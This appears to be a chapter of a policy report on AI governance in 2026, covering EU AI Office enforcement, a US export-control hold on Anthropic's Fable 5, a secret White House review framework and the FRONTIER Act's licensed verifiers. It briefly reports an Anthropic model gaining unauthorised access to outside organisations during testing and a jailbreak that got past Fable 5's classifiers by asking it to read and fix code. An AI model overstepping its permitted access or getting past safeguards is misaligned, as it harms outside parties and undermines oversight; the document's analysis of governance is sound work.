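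The voting rule also makes it harder for a high estimate to lead to an alert. The European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires a majority of all members, so 31 of the 60 must agree. If 25 thought the risk was 1 in 1,000 and 35 thought it was 1 in 100,000, the panel would issue no alert. A majority rule protects developers from a few alarmist members, but informed people often disagree widely about unlikely disasters, and the rule may also suppress a correct warning from a minority.

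The panel needs the agreement of only a third of its members, or 20 people, to request information from a developer, with one member acting as rapporteur. The Commission decides whether to send the request. For example, if panel members suspect that a company's 2% figure for attacks getting past its safeguards is too low, they could request the test results behind it.

### The record up to December 2026

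Most leading Western developers signed the Code when it opened for signature in the summer of 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The leading Chinese developers were not on the first published list of signatories either. Judging by the scores Stelling and colleagues gave twelve companies that December, signing did not quickly lead to precise frameworks, though the Commission could not yet fine anyone.

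MLex, a regulatory news service, reported in 2025 that the Commission was relying on alerts from the panel to investigate possible violations in that first year, before its own powers began. But the Commission appointed the panel only two months before those powers took effect, so for most of the year nobody could issue an alert.

Formal enforcement began on 24 August 2026, when the AI Office sent its first requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that some companies received no request because the Commission was already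 in close dialogue with them. Informal talks may produce answers sooner, but the penalty for misleading answers applies to formal requests.

Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, and that the AI Office had found the documents they supplied voluntarily insufficient. The Commission wanted to know more about two incidents from the summer: OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

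The Commission could open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced a model evaluation under Article 92, an order under Article 93 or a fine. It also had not announced a qualified alert, although the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of their models.

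Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. The Code requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. It sets no minimum for deaths or financial losses, so it should cover attacks that California's law misses. Benifei's complaint does not prove that OpenAI broke this rule. The company could have published its post before the five days were up, or believed that the rule did not apply to an experiment.

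The main legal question now is whether the Act covers experiments. Lawyers doubt that the research exemption lets the Commission pursue either company, since both incidents happened during testing. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's thinking believe it could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research. The Code supports this argument, because signatories undertake to assess risks throughout a model's life, including its development. But the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the reach of the law. If the lawyers are right, the Commission's powers will begin roughly when a model is released, and until then the developer alone will judge the risk.

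### Thirty-six people

About 140 people worked at the AI Office in June 2026, 40 of them on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). A month later, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that would use the new enforcement powers at 36 people. Neither figure separates engineers from lawyers and policy officials, so the number who could test a frontier model must be lower. The UK institute, which had no enforcement duties, had more than 100 technical staff in 2025.

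These few people have to read Model Reports that may contain thousands of pages of test results, keep up with developers that release a new model every few weeks, and build cases that would hold up in court. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism within the EU of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. By November, civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement.

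The office can get more help. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing and can hire independent experts for an evaluation. The EU's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic offered access to its Mythos model, supports the Commission department that houses the office. But someone on the permanent staff has to notice that an estimate looks wrong before the office can send an expert to check it.

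### Can the office reject an estimate?

A developer that writes both the risk estimate and the acceptance criteria can make one fit the other. It could set its next risk tier just above what its new model can do, describe the remaining risk as "moderate", and explain why moderate risk is acceptable. It would then have completed every step in the table, but every answer would have been written by employees of the company that wanted to sell the model.

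The EU's answer is that the AI Office does not have to accept what developers submit. The Code requires "state-of-the-art" methods and "appropriate" criteria, and the office can find that a developer's methods or criteria fall short. The Commission can then require changes or impose a fine for breaching Article 55. AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports the EU's position that the Act is strong enough because companies must assess and reduce risks under threat of huge fines or even bans.

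The AI Office's powers go well beyond those of any American state. The office is also unusually well placed to compare developers, because it can read every signatory's unredacted framework. The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and practice, beyond what developers generally accept as best practice. If one company finds a better way to estimate the risk of a cyberattack, the office can ask the others why they do not use it. This works against the clauses Stelling and colleagues found, which let a company relax its safeguards because a rival has done so.

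But an optimistic judgment is harder to reject than a bad method. If an official told the developer in the invented example that 10% of attacks would get past its safeguards, not 2%, the official would be replacing one defensible guess with another, and the company's lawyers would point this out. It may be better to challenge the safety margin. The official could accept the estimate and, without knowing the true risk, still find a tenfold margin too small for a risk on which informed people disagree so widely.

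The Commission could also arrange its own evaluation under Article 92 and act on the result. It would then hold, in some form, three of the four powers from the first section: estimating the risk, deciding in effect how much is too much, and restricting the model. A 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe might well justify "serious and substantiated concern", but neither the Act nor the Code sets a numerical threshold for it, and no court has interpreted the phrase.

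All this would probably happen after the model had reached the public. If the office received a report on release day and took three months to find it inadequate, businesses across Europe would depend on the model by then, and the developer might already have replaced it. The Commission would have to justify taking away a product in use, whereas a regulator that approves models in advance can withhold approval until the developer makes a better argument. The possibility of a later fine may make developers more careful before release, but the Commission has not yet imposed one.

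The decision would also be political, because the AI Office is part of the Commission and not an independent agency. The Commission negotiates on trade and security with a US administration that opposes international regulation of AI, and withdrawing an American company's flagship model would have consequences far outside the office's expertise. Virkkunen acknowledged the administration's opposition this autumn and said that the EU would keep enforcing its rules.

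## The US government's holds on releases in 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced two AI models off the market, without a statute for the purpose. It then got a second company to delay a launch, and in August it presented leading developers with a review procedure that it declined to publish. Officials maintained that companies remained free to release what they liked. The European Union had written a power to withdraw AI models into law but had not used it by December 2026.

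### From Mythos to an executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic shared its Claude Mythos model with a limited group of companies and institutions. It warned that the model's ability to find security flaws made it too risky to distribute more widely. By June about 200 firms had access, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

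The Trump administration had dismissed most proposals for AI safety rules, but by early May its officials were considering a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them (Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, 2026). A draft executive order proposed 90 days of testing before release. The White House scrapped the draft in May after weeks of internal conflict, and President Trump signed a smaller version without ceremony on 2 June (The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*).

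### What the order set up

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary review framework.

The benchmark measures how good AI models are at hacking. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop the benchmark. The NSA's director consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, then decides whether a model is covered.

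Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who receive the model early. The 30 days come before the partners receive it, so the public might wait longer than a month.

The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. But this disclaimer covers only that section, and another clause preserves whatever authority agencies have under other laws. An agency could therefore look to those laws for the power to stop a release, and the Commerce Department did so ten days later.

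Developers have little say in the designation. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), said the NSA decides through a classified benchmark "you can't see or contest". Developers can decline only the next step, which is handing over the model. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", and the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

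The benchmark also covers only cyber capability. A model that could help somebody make a biological weapon might fall below the threshold.

### Two estimates of Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released its next model in two versions. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to selected cyber defenders. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

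On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak). At least five other companies also called officials. The next day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model and then, by the company's account, gave it 90 minutes to do so. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

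The government has not published a probability or grade for the risk it saw. It reportedly reasoned that Mythos had reached a new level of hacking ability. An administration official told Axios that no other model surpassed that level, which would make a flaw in Fable's safeguards more serious than one in a rival's. A person familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had dismissed the problem as isolated when the company should have fixed it or paused access.

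Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the weakness was narrow. The company described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any trick.

Anthropic later tested this claim more fully. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the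 report, because the researchers had asked the sort of questions that ordinary defenders ask.

Anthropic and the government may have been estimating different things. Anthropic's evidence concerns how much harm this one jailbreak would allow, which may well be almost none. But outsiders had got past the safeguards within about two days of launch, and an official could reasonably ask how long it would take somebody to find a more harmful jailbreak. In the invented example from the first section, Anthropic's evidence would lower the estimated chance that the model's help turns a failed attack into a success, while the official's concern would raise the estimated share of attempts that get past the safeguards.

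Anthropic's position lends that worry some support. The company expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It was relying on monitoring to catch attackers quickly and on thousands of hours of testing, some of it by the US and British governments, in which nobody had found one.

Anthropic disclosed much more of its evidence than the government did, although it ran the comparisons itself. Anthropic said that officials gave it only verbal evidence and that Lutnick did not explain the specific danger in his letter. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risk. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's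 testing institute. He also said that no other department had reviewed the letter and that the law did not require such a review.

Publishing CAISI's evaluation would have done much to settle the dispute. But Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the executive order.

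### How the controls ended

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he referred to "significant progress" and to a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the controls, he withdrew them for both models. He cited his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

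Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for research.

The repair, a classifier aimed at one technique, does not explain the reversal very well. It does little about undiscovered techniques, which were the better reason for concern. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that about the old ones, it is hard to see which estimate justified the order. Perhaps Anthropic's promises mattered more than the classifier, but that is a guess, since the public knows CAISI's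 view only through Anthropic, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear what changes had satisfied the department.

A pause by itself removes little risk. If the outsider's invented figure of 1 in 1,000 a year is right and the risk is spread evenly over the year, an 18-day hold avoids about a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe. On the developer's figure, it avoids a 1 in 2 million chance. A hold removes much more risk if somebody uses the time to make the model permanently safer.

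The order's legal basis was also weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but applied it to every foreigner. It is also doubtful that answering a user's prompt counts as exporting a model, because the user never receives the model. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department extends export controls to advanced AI models* (2026), identified some public basis for the department's finding of risk but no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. But most lawsuits take much longer than eighteen days, so a developer in the same position could hardly rely on a court to restore its model.

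### The GPT-5.6 preview

Before the Anthropic dispute had ended, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The article's source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick also called Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to warn him against a public release without approval.

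On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview of GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)). OpenAI said in its announcement that it did so at the government's request. CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions.

On 8 July Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model, which it did the next day. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, and Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reported his account. But a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted". On 30 June, Lutnick had announced that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

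The official was right that no law obliged OpenAI to wait. But Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. OpenAI had just seen a rival lose its best product in an afternoon, so a request from the same officials would have been difficult to refuse.

### The unpublished framework

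The White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August but did not release it. The executive order classifies the benchmark, not the framework, but an official told Axios that the government did not have to "broadcast" everything that was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

Leading companies discussed the framework at the White House on 4 August, and some of its contents leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published that day, reports that the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national-security risks. The framework doesn't define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Several officials share the review. For up to 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment that keeps detailed logs of who uses it and limits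 employees' access.

Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes the last point to mean that a developer's own staff could use the model less, or not at all, during the review. This would restrict internal use, which most of the arrangements in earlier sections barely address. It would also slow developers' research, because they use their strongest models for it.

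Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testers can then examine the safeguards that the public will get. But testing this late, as the UK institute also does, doesn't cover the months when the developer is already using the model internally. By the time testing starts, the developer also has a launch date and is least willing to make changes.

The framework exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is odd in terms of risk, because nobody can recall weights from thousands of computers, whereas Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) that if the government took its own action in June at face value, he did not see how it could permit an open model at Mythos's level. Officials may have exempted all open models because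 the US government cannot oblige Chinese developers to submit theirs, and a rule for American models alone would hold back only American developers.

It is hard to tell how much the White House framework has changed. When OpenAI announced Astra's "Critical" rating on 1 September, it justified the release under its own safety framework. It described self-imposed delays and did not mention a government review. The model went first to businesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), much as GPT-5.6 had gone first to selected partners. A week later, the White House framework was still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

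### Secrecy, unequal treatment and political capture

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition of left and right that wants the government to publish the framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Nolan that a "de facto licensing regime" was emerging in secret and would be more arbitrary than anything under President Biden. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the public would learn neither the criteria nor the reasoning behind any result.

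In June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had asked Lutnick what standard he had applied, whether he had measured other models against it, and what would have to change before he lifted the controls (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They were in effect asking for the risk limit. Without such a limit, a developer cannot know in advance whether its model will pass, and outsiders cannot check that two developers faced the same test.

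Anthropic lost a model that hundreds of millions of people could use, while OpenAI had to stagger a launch. An innocent explanation is that Fable 5 was already on sale, so it was too late for a delay, and Anthropic had refused to withdraw it voluntarily.

The order on Fable 5 may also have a less innocent explanation. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company insisted on limits to the military use of its models. If that dispute influenced officials' judgment of Fable 5, the order was a case of political capture. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's record of retaliation leaves little reason to give it the benefit of the doubt. It gives the hypothetical examples of a president holding back one company's model while clearing one from a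 competitor in which his family had invested, or giving his own party early access before an election.

The evidence is mixed on whether officials were settling a score with Anthropic. OpenAI had no such feud with the government and still had to wait, and Anthropic got its models back in under three weeks. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But the Pentagon affirmed its own ban on Mythos in September. A published standard would also protect honest officials, who could point to it if accused of acting on a grudge.

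Companies could also exploit the system. At least six companies called the administration about Fable 5, and Axios names only Amazon. They may all have been sincere, but if a few calls and an unpublished report can take a product off the market within a day, a company will eventually be tempted to do this to a competitor.

### Why officials might need secrecy and speed

National-security agencies know which foreign groups are preparing attacks and which weaknesses in power grids or military networks remain open. Developers don't have access to this information, so their risk estimates leave it out. If the NSA published its benchmark, it might reveal what the agency fears most, and developers could train their models to score below the threshold. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, responded favourably to the order, treating frontier AI as a national-security challenge and the order's classified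 benchmarks as part of the foundations for handling it.

Officials may also have to act within hours. About a day passed between Amazon's call and Lutnick's letter. If the jailbreak had really given every user Mythos's full hacking ability, the European procedure of consultations and written replies would have been far too slow, and California's law gives officials no power to intervene. McGuire thinks the danger is real and credits the administration with recognising it, although he calls its methods chaotic. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that is transparent and "grounded in technical facts".

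All this justifies a fast order on secret evidence, but not leaving the order unexamined afterwards. Congress could let officials suspend a model at once but end the suspension after two weeks unless they convinced a judge, in a closed hearing if necessary. The Center for American Progress proposes something similar, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. The MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, would give pre-release approval a statutory basis.

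The June order is also a weak example of the need for secrecy. The only publicly known evidence came from a private company's researchers, and Anthropic was free to show it to Moussouris. If officials also held classified evidence, they could have shown it to the four House members, who had offered to attend a classified briefing.

### Thirty days and the pace of releases

| Model or rule | Form of the hold | Length |
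|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Export-control letter, after release | 18 days |
| Mythos 5 | The same letter | 14 days, then a partial return |
| GPT-5.6 | Request, before release | 13 days from preview to public launch |
| August framework | Voluntary review, before release | Up to 30 days |

Thirty days is a reasonable time for testing one model, and about as long as the EU's Code of Practice suggests for outside evaluators.

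A full review looks long compared with the release schedule. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. That is roughly one every twelve days. If all four had gone through a full review, officials would have been reviewing two or three Google models at a time, as well as other developers' models.

If the government had enough testers to review several models at once, overlapping reviews would delay each release by up to a month but need not reduce the number of models released. CAISI probably doesn't have enough, given its small budget. Officials could save effort by reviewing only models clearly more capable than those they have already tested, but "state-of-the-art" is still undefined, so outsiders cannot tell whether a model like Neon would qualify.

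A month is also only enough time to run tests that already exist. The Zero Energy network took five months to build, and Google would release about a dozen models in that time at its autumn pace.

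## Licensed private verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body that the government licenses to judge whether a developer's risk management is adequate. The FRONTIER Act, which six members of the House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire an IVO, but they would not need its approval before releasing a model. The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had no law written for that purpose when he took Fable 5 off the market in June.

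### Where the idea came from

Governments struggle to hire people who understand frontier models, and developers can dismiss reviewers they invite in. Supporters of licensed verifiers hope to avoid both problems. In 2019 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. A government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them, and developers would have to hire one of these regulators.

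California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, took a similar approach. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, sponsored it. As first drafted, the bill let the Attorney General license private bodies to certify AI models. Certification was voluntary and would give developers some protection against lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act makes verification compulsory for the largest developers and gives the legal protection to the verifier.

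The federal bill developed from the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) published on 4 June 2026. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override state AI laws. Trahan wrote that she joined him because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos.

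The draft covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the draft as a large expansion of the Illinois audit rule, with IVO audits twice a year and a liability shield for the IVOs. After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors reworked its Commerce Department provisions into the FRONTIER Act.

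### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) sorts developers into tiers by computation, revenue and spending. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each release; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
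| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Hire an IVO |

A developer must meet both financial tests to enter a higher tier. A company that had spent $20 billion on training but sold less than $50 million of products would stay in the lowest tier, with no auditor or verifier, however dangerous its unreleased models were. The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who can raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let a company train a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, only Congress could bring that company under the law.

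The FRONTIER Act defines a serious incident more broadly than California does. Any loss of control over a frontier model counts, even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack within three days of learning of it.

The annual compliance audit resembles the one in Illinois. An auditor, who needs no licence, checks whether the developer has substantially complied with its own framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result. The developer must let the auditor see unredacted records, but may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies. The developer then publishes a redacted version of the audit.

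### What a verifier would do

An IVO would judge whether the framework, and everything else the developer does about catastrophic risk, is good enough. This would cover models the developer uses only in-house as well as those it sells.

The developer must give the IVO timely access to the unredacted records, staff and systems that the IVO reasonably needs. The developer may impose security rules, but only narrow ones that protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO must disclose any material limit on what it saw. A developer that refused an IVO's request would risk a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

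At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer has no formal chance to soften it first. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond to any recommended corrections, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether that response is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy. The Under Secretary can review redactions that look excessive.

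The bill does not require the developer to make the corrections. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which might create such a duty. Until then, a developer could receive a damning report, describe some modest changes, and keep selling the model even if its IVO called the changes inadequate.

The bill also does not require a judgment before release, so a model can reach the public before anybody outside the company has decided whether it is safe enough. A developer that launched a model every month could launch six between two reports. This arrangement does spare developers a wait before every minor release. If new information shows that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, the IVO must say so within seven days of reaching that conclusion. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident or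 a major change to a model. These provisions would work best if the IVO had watched the model during development, which its right of access allows.

### From a referral to an order

If an IVO decides that a model's safeguards fall short in a way that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, but is not required to. The Secretary can also take these steps without a referral.

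The crucial phrase is "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of disaster, so a risk can count as imminent even if the disaster is not near. In the invented example from the first section, an official could argue that a model already on sale with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe meets the definition today. A court might read the definition more narrowly, because otherwise the word "imminent" would add almost nothing.

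| | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | The Secretary's preliminary view that the risk exists | A written finding with facts and reasons |
| Maximum length | 45 days | 90 days, renewable after a new finding |
| Where the developer can contest it | At a hearing in the Commerce Department | In the federal district court in Washington, D.C. |

Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent to wait. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the department must hand over the information it relied on and show that adequate evidence supports the order. Anthropic had no comparable protections in June. Every order must also state the conditions for lifting it.

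Under the bill, courts cannot review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one, unless a developer claims that the law is unconstitutional. The Secretary could impose a hold like the one on Fable 5, keep it in place for six weeks and let it lapse without a judge ever deciding whether it was justified. A court can overturn a final order that is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. The judge would therefore ask whether the Secretary's reasoning was defensible, which is an easier test to meet than whether the risk estimate was right.

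The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. LawAI had urged Congress to legislate because the government was relying on legally doubtful powers that gave companies no due process. But the rule depends on the reason officials give, so it might not cover an export-control letter that mentioned only foreign military intelligence.

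### Benefits against catastrophe

An IVO measures a developer against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as safeguards adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The draft Great American AI Act already used the term, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

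Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act for setting "one public standard", which it describes as the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. But the standard's definition includes benefits, so whoever applies it has to estimate those too, and two models with the same risk could get opposite verdicts.

If the catastrophe in the invented example would cost $10 trillion, about as much as a severe pandemic, the expected loss is $100 million a year on the developer's estimate of 1 in 100,000 and $10 billion a year on the outsider's estimate of 1 in 1,000. The developer might also put the model's benefits at $20 billion a year, while a sceptic who counts only what it adds to existing models might put them at $2 billion.

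| Illustrative figures | Risk of 1 in 100,000 | Risk of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of $20 billion | Passes | Passes |
| Benefits of $2 billion | Passes | Fails |

The outsider's high risk estimate changes the result only if it is combined with the lower estimate of benefits. The assumed damage matters as much. If the catastrophe caused only $1 billion of damage, the lowest figure in the bill's definition, even the outsider would put the expected loss at $1 million a year, and almost any product worth selling would pass.

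The table treats "outweigh" as a comparison of averages, which the bill does not require. A verifier could give extra weight to irreversible disasters. It would also have to decide how to weigh deaths against dollars, whether to count benefits to the developer's shareholders, and whether staying ahead of China is a benefit of a particular model. The bill gives no guidance on any of these choices. It does tilt the comparison somewhat toward benefits, because it counts every anticipated benefit but counts a harm only if a single incident could pass the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

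Including benefits makes sense because a limit on risk alone would treat a model that writes advertisements the same as one that speeds up vaccine research. But the benchmark sets no maximum risk, so the tolerable risk rises with the model's value. A model expected to bring in $1 trillion a year would pass, on expected value, even with a 1 in 20 chance each year of causing the $10 trillion catastrophe. Few people outside the industry would accept that trade-off, and those who bore the risk might receive little of the money.

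The Secretary's orders follow a different test, which does not consider a model's benefits. The Secretary could suspend a very useful model even if it satisfied its IVO. A nearly useless model that failed the benchmark could stay on sale because its risk was not "imminent".

### Whose estimates would count

The bill doesn't specify whose estimates of benefit and risk go into the comparison. In practice the IVO would choose them, since it writes the assessment. It would probably rely on the developer for estimates of benefit, because the developer knows how customers use its models and has its own sales forecasts. An IVO that hired biologists and security researchers would struggle to challenge a revenue projection. The conflict of interest that the bill tries to remove from risk estimates could therefore easily affect the benefit estimates.

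The Under Secretary has some control over methods. To get a licence, an applicant must submit a plan setting out its benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the Under Secretary must find every element adequate. Expert panels on particular catastrophic risks can advise on the decision. The Under Secretary could require each plan to explain how the IVO will estimate benefits, or require the IVO to test how far a verdict depends on contested figures.

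A developer can still choose among licensed methods. Suppose two IVOs have approved plans and reasonable methods, but one would put the yearly risk from a new model at 1 in 100,000 and the other at 1 in 1,000. The developer can guess from their earlier reports which one will give the lower estimate, and hire it. This is close to the rule described in the first section, under which a single admissible estimate below the limit is enough. The Under Secretary could prevent this only by refusing the more optimistic firm a licence, which would be hard to justify if its method were sound.

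### Verifiers and their customers

The bill says a developer "shall retain" an IVO, so the developer would choose the firm and presumably pay it. Oddly, the bill bans fees that depend on results only for the compliance auditor, even though the IVO's judgment matters more than the auditor's. It leaves IVOs' conflicts of interest and funding to the Under Secretary's rules.

The market would also be very small. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, says in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that the bill covers only a "handful of companies". If six developers needed an IVO and three firms had licences, each firm would have two clients on average. The bill does not stop a developer from changing verifiers after a harsh report, so such a report could cost a firm half its income.

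Fathom sees competition as an advantage, because rival verifiers can improve their methods while the government revokes the licence of any whose work "does not hold up in the field". This should work for frequent failures, but catastrophes are too rare to reveal which verifiers are lenient. Suppose a careless IVO gave its customers easy assessments and approved ten models, each with a true catastrophic risk of 1 in 1,000 a year. There would still be about a 99% chance of a year without a catastrophe.

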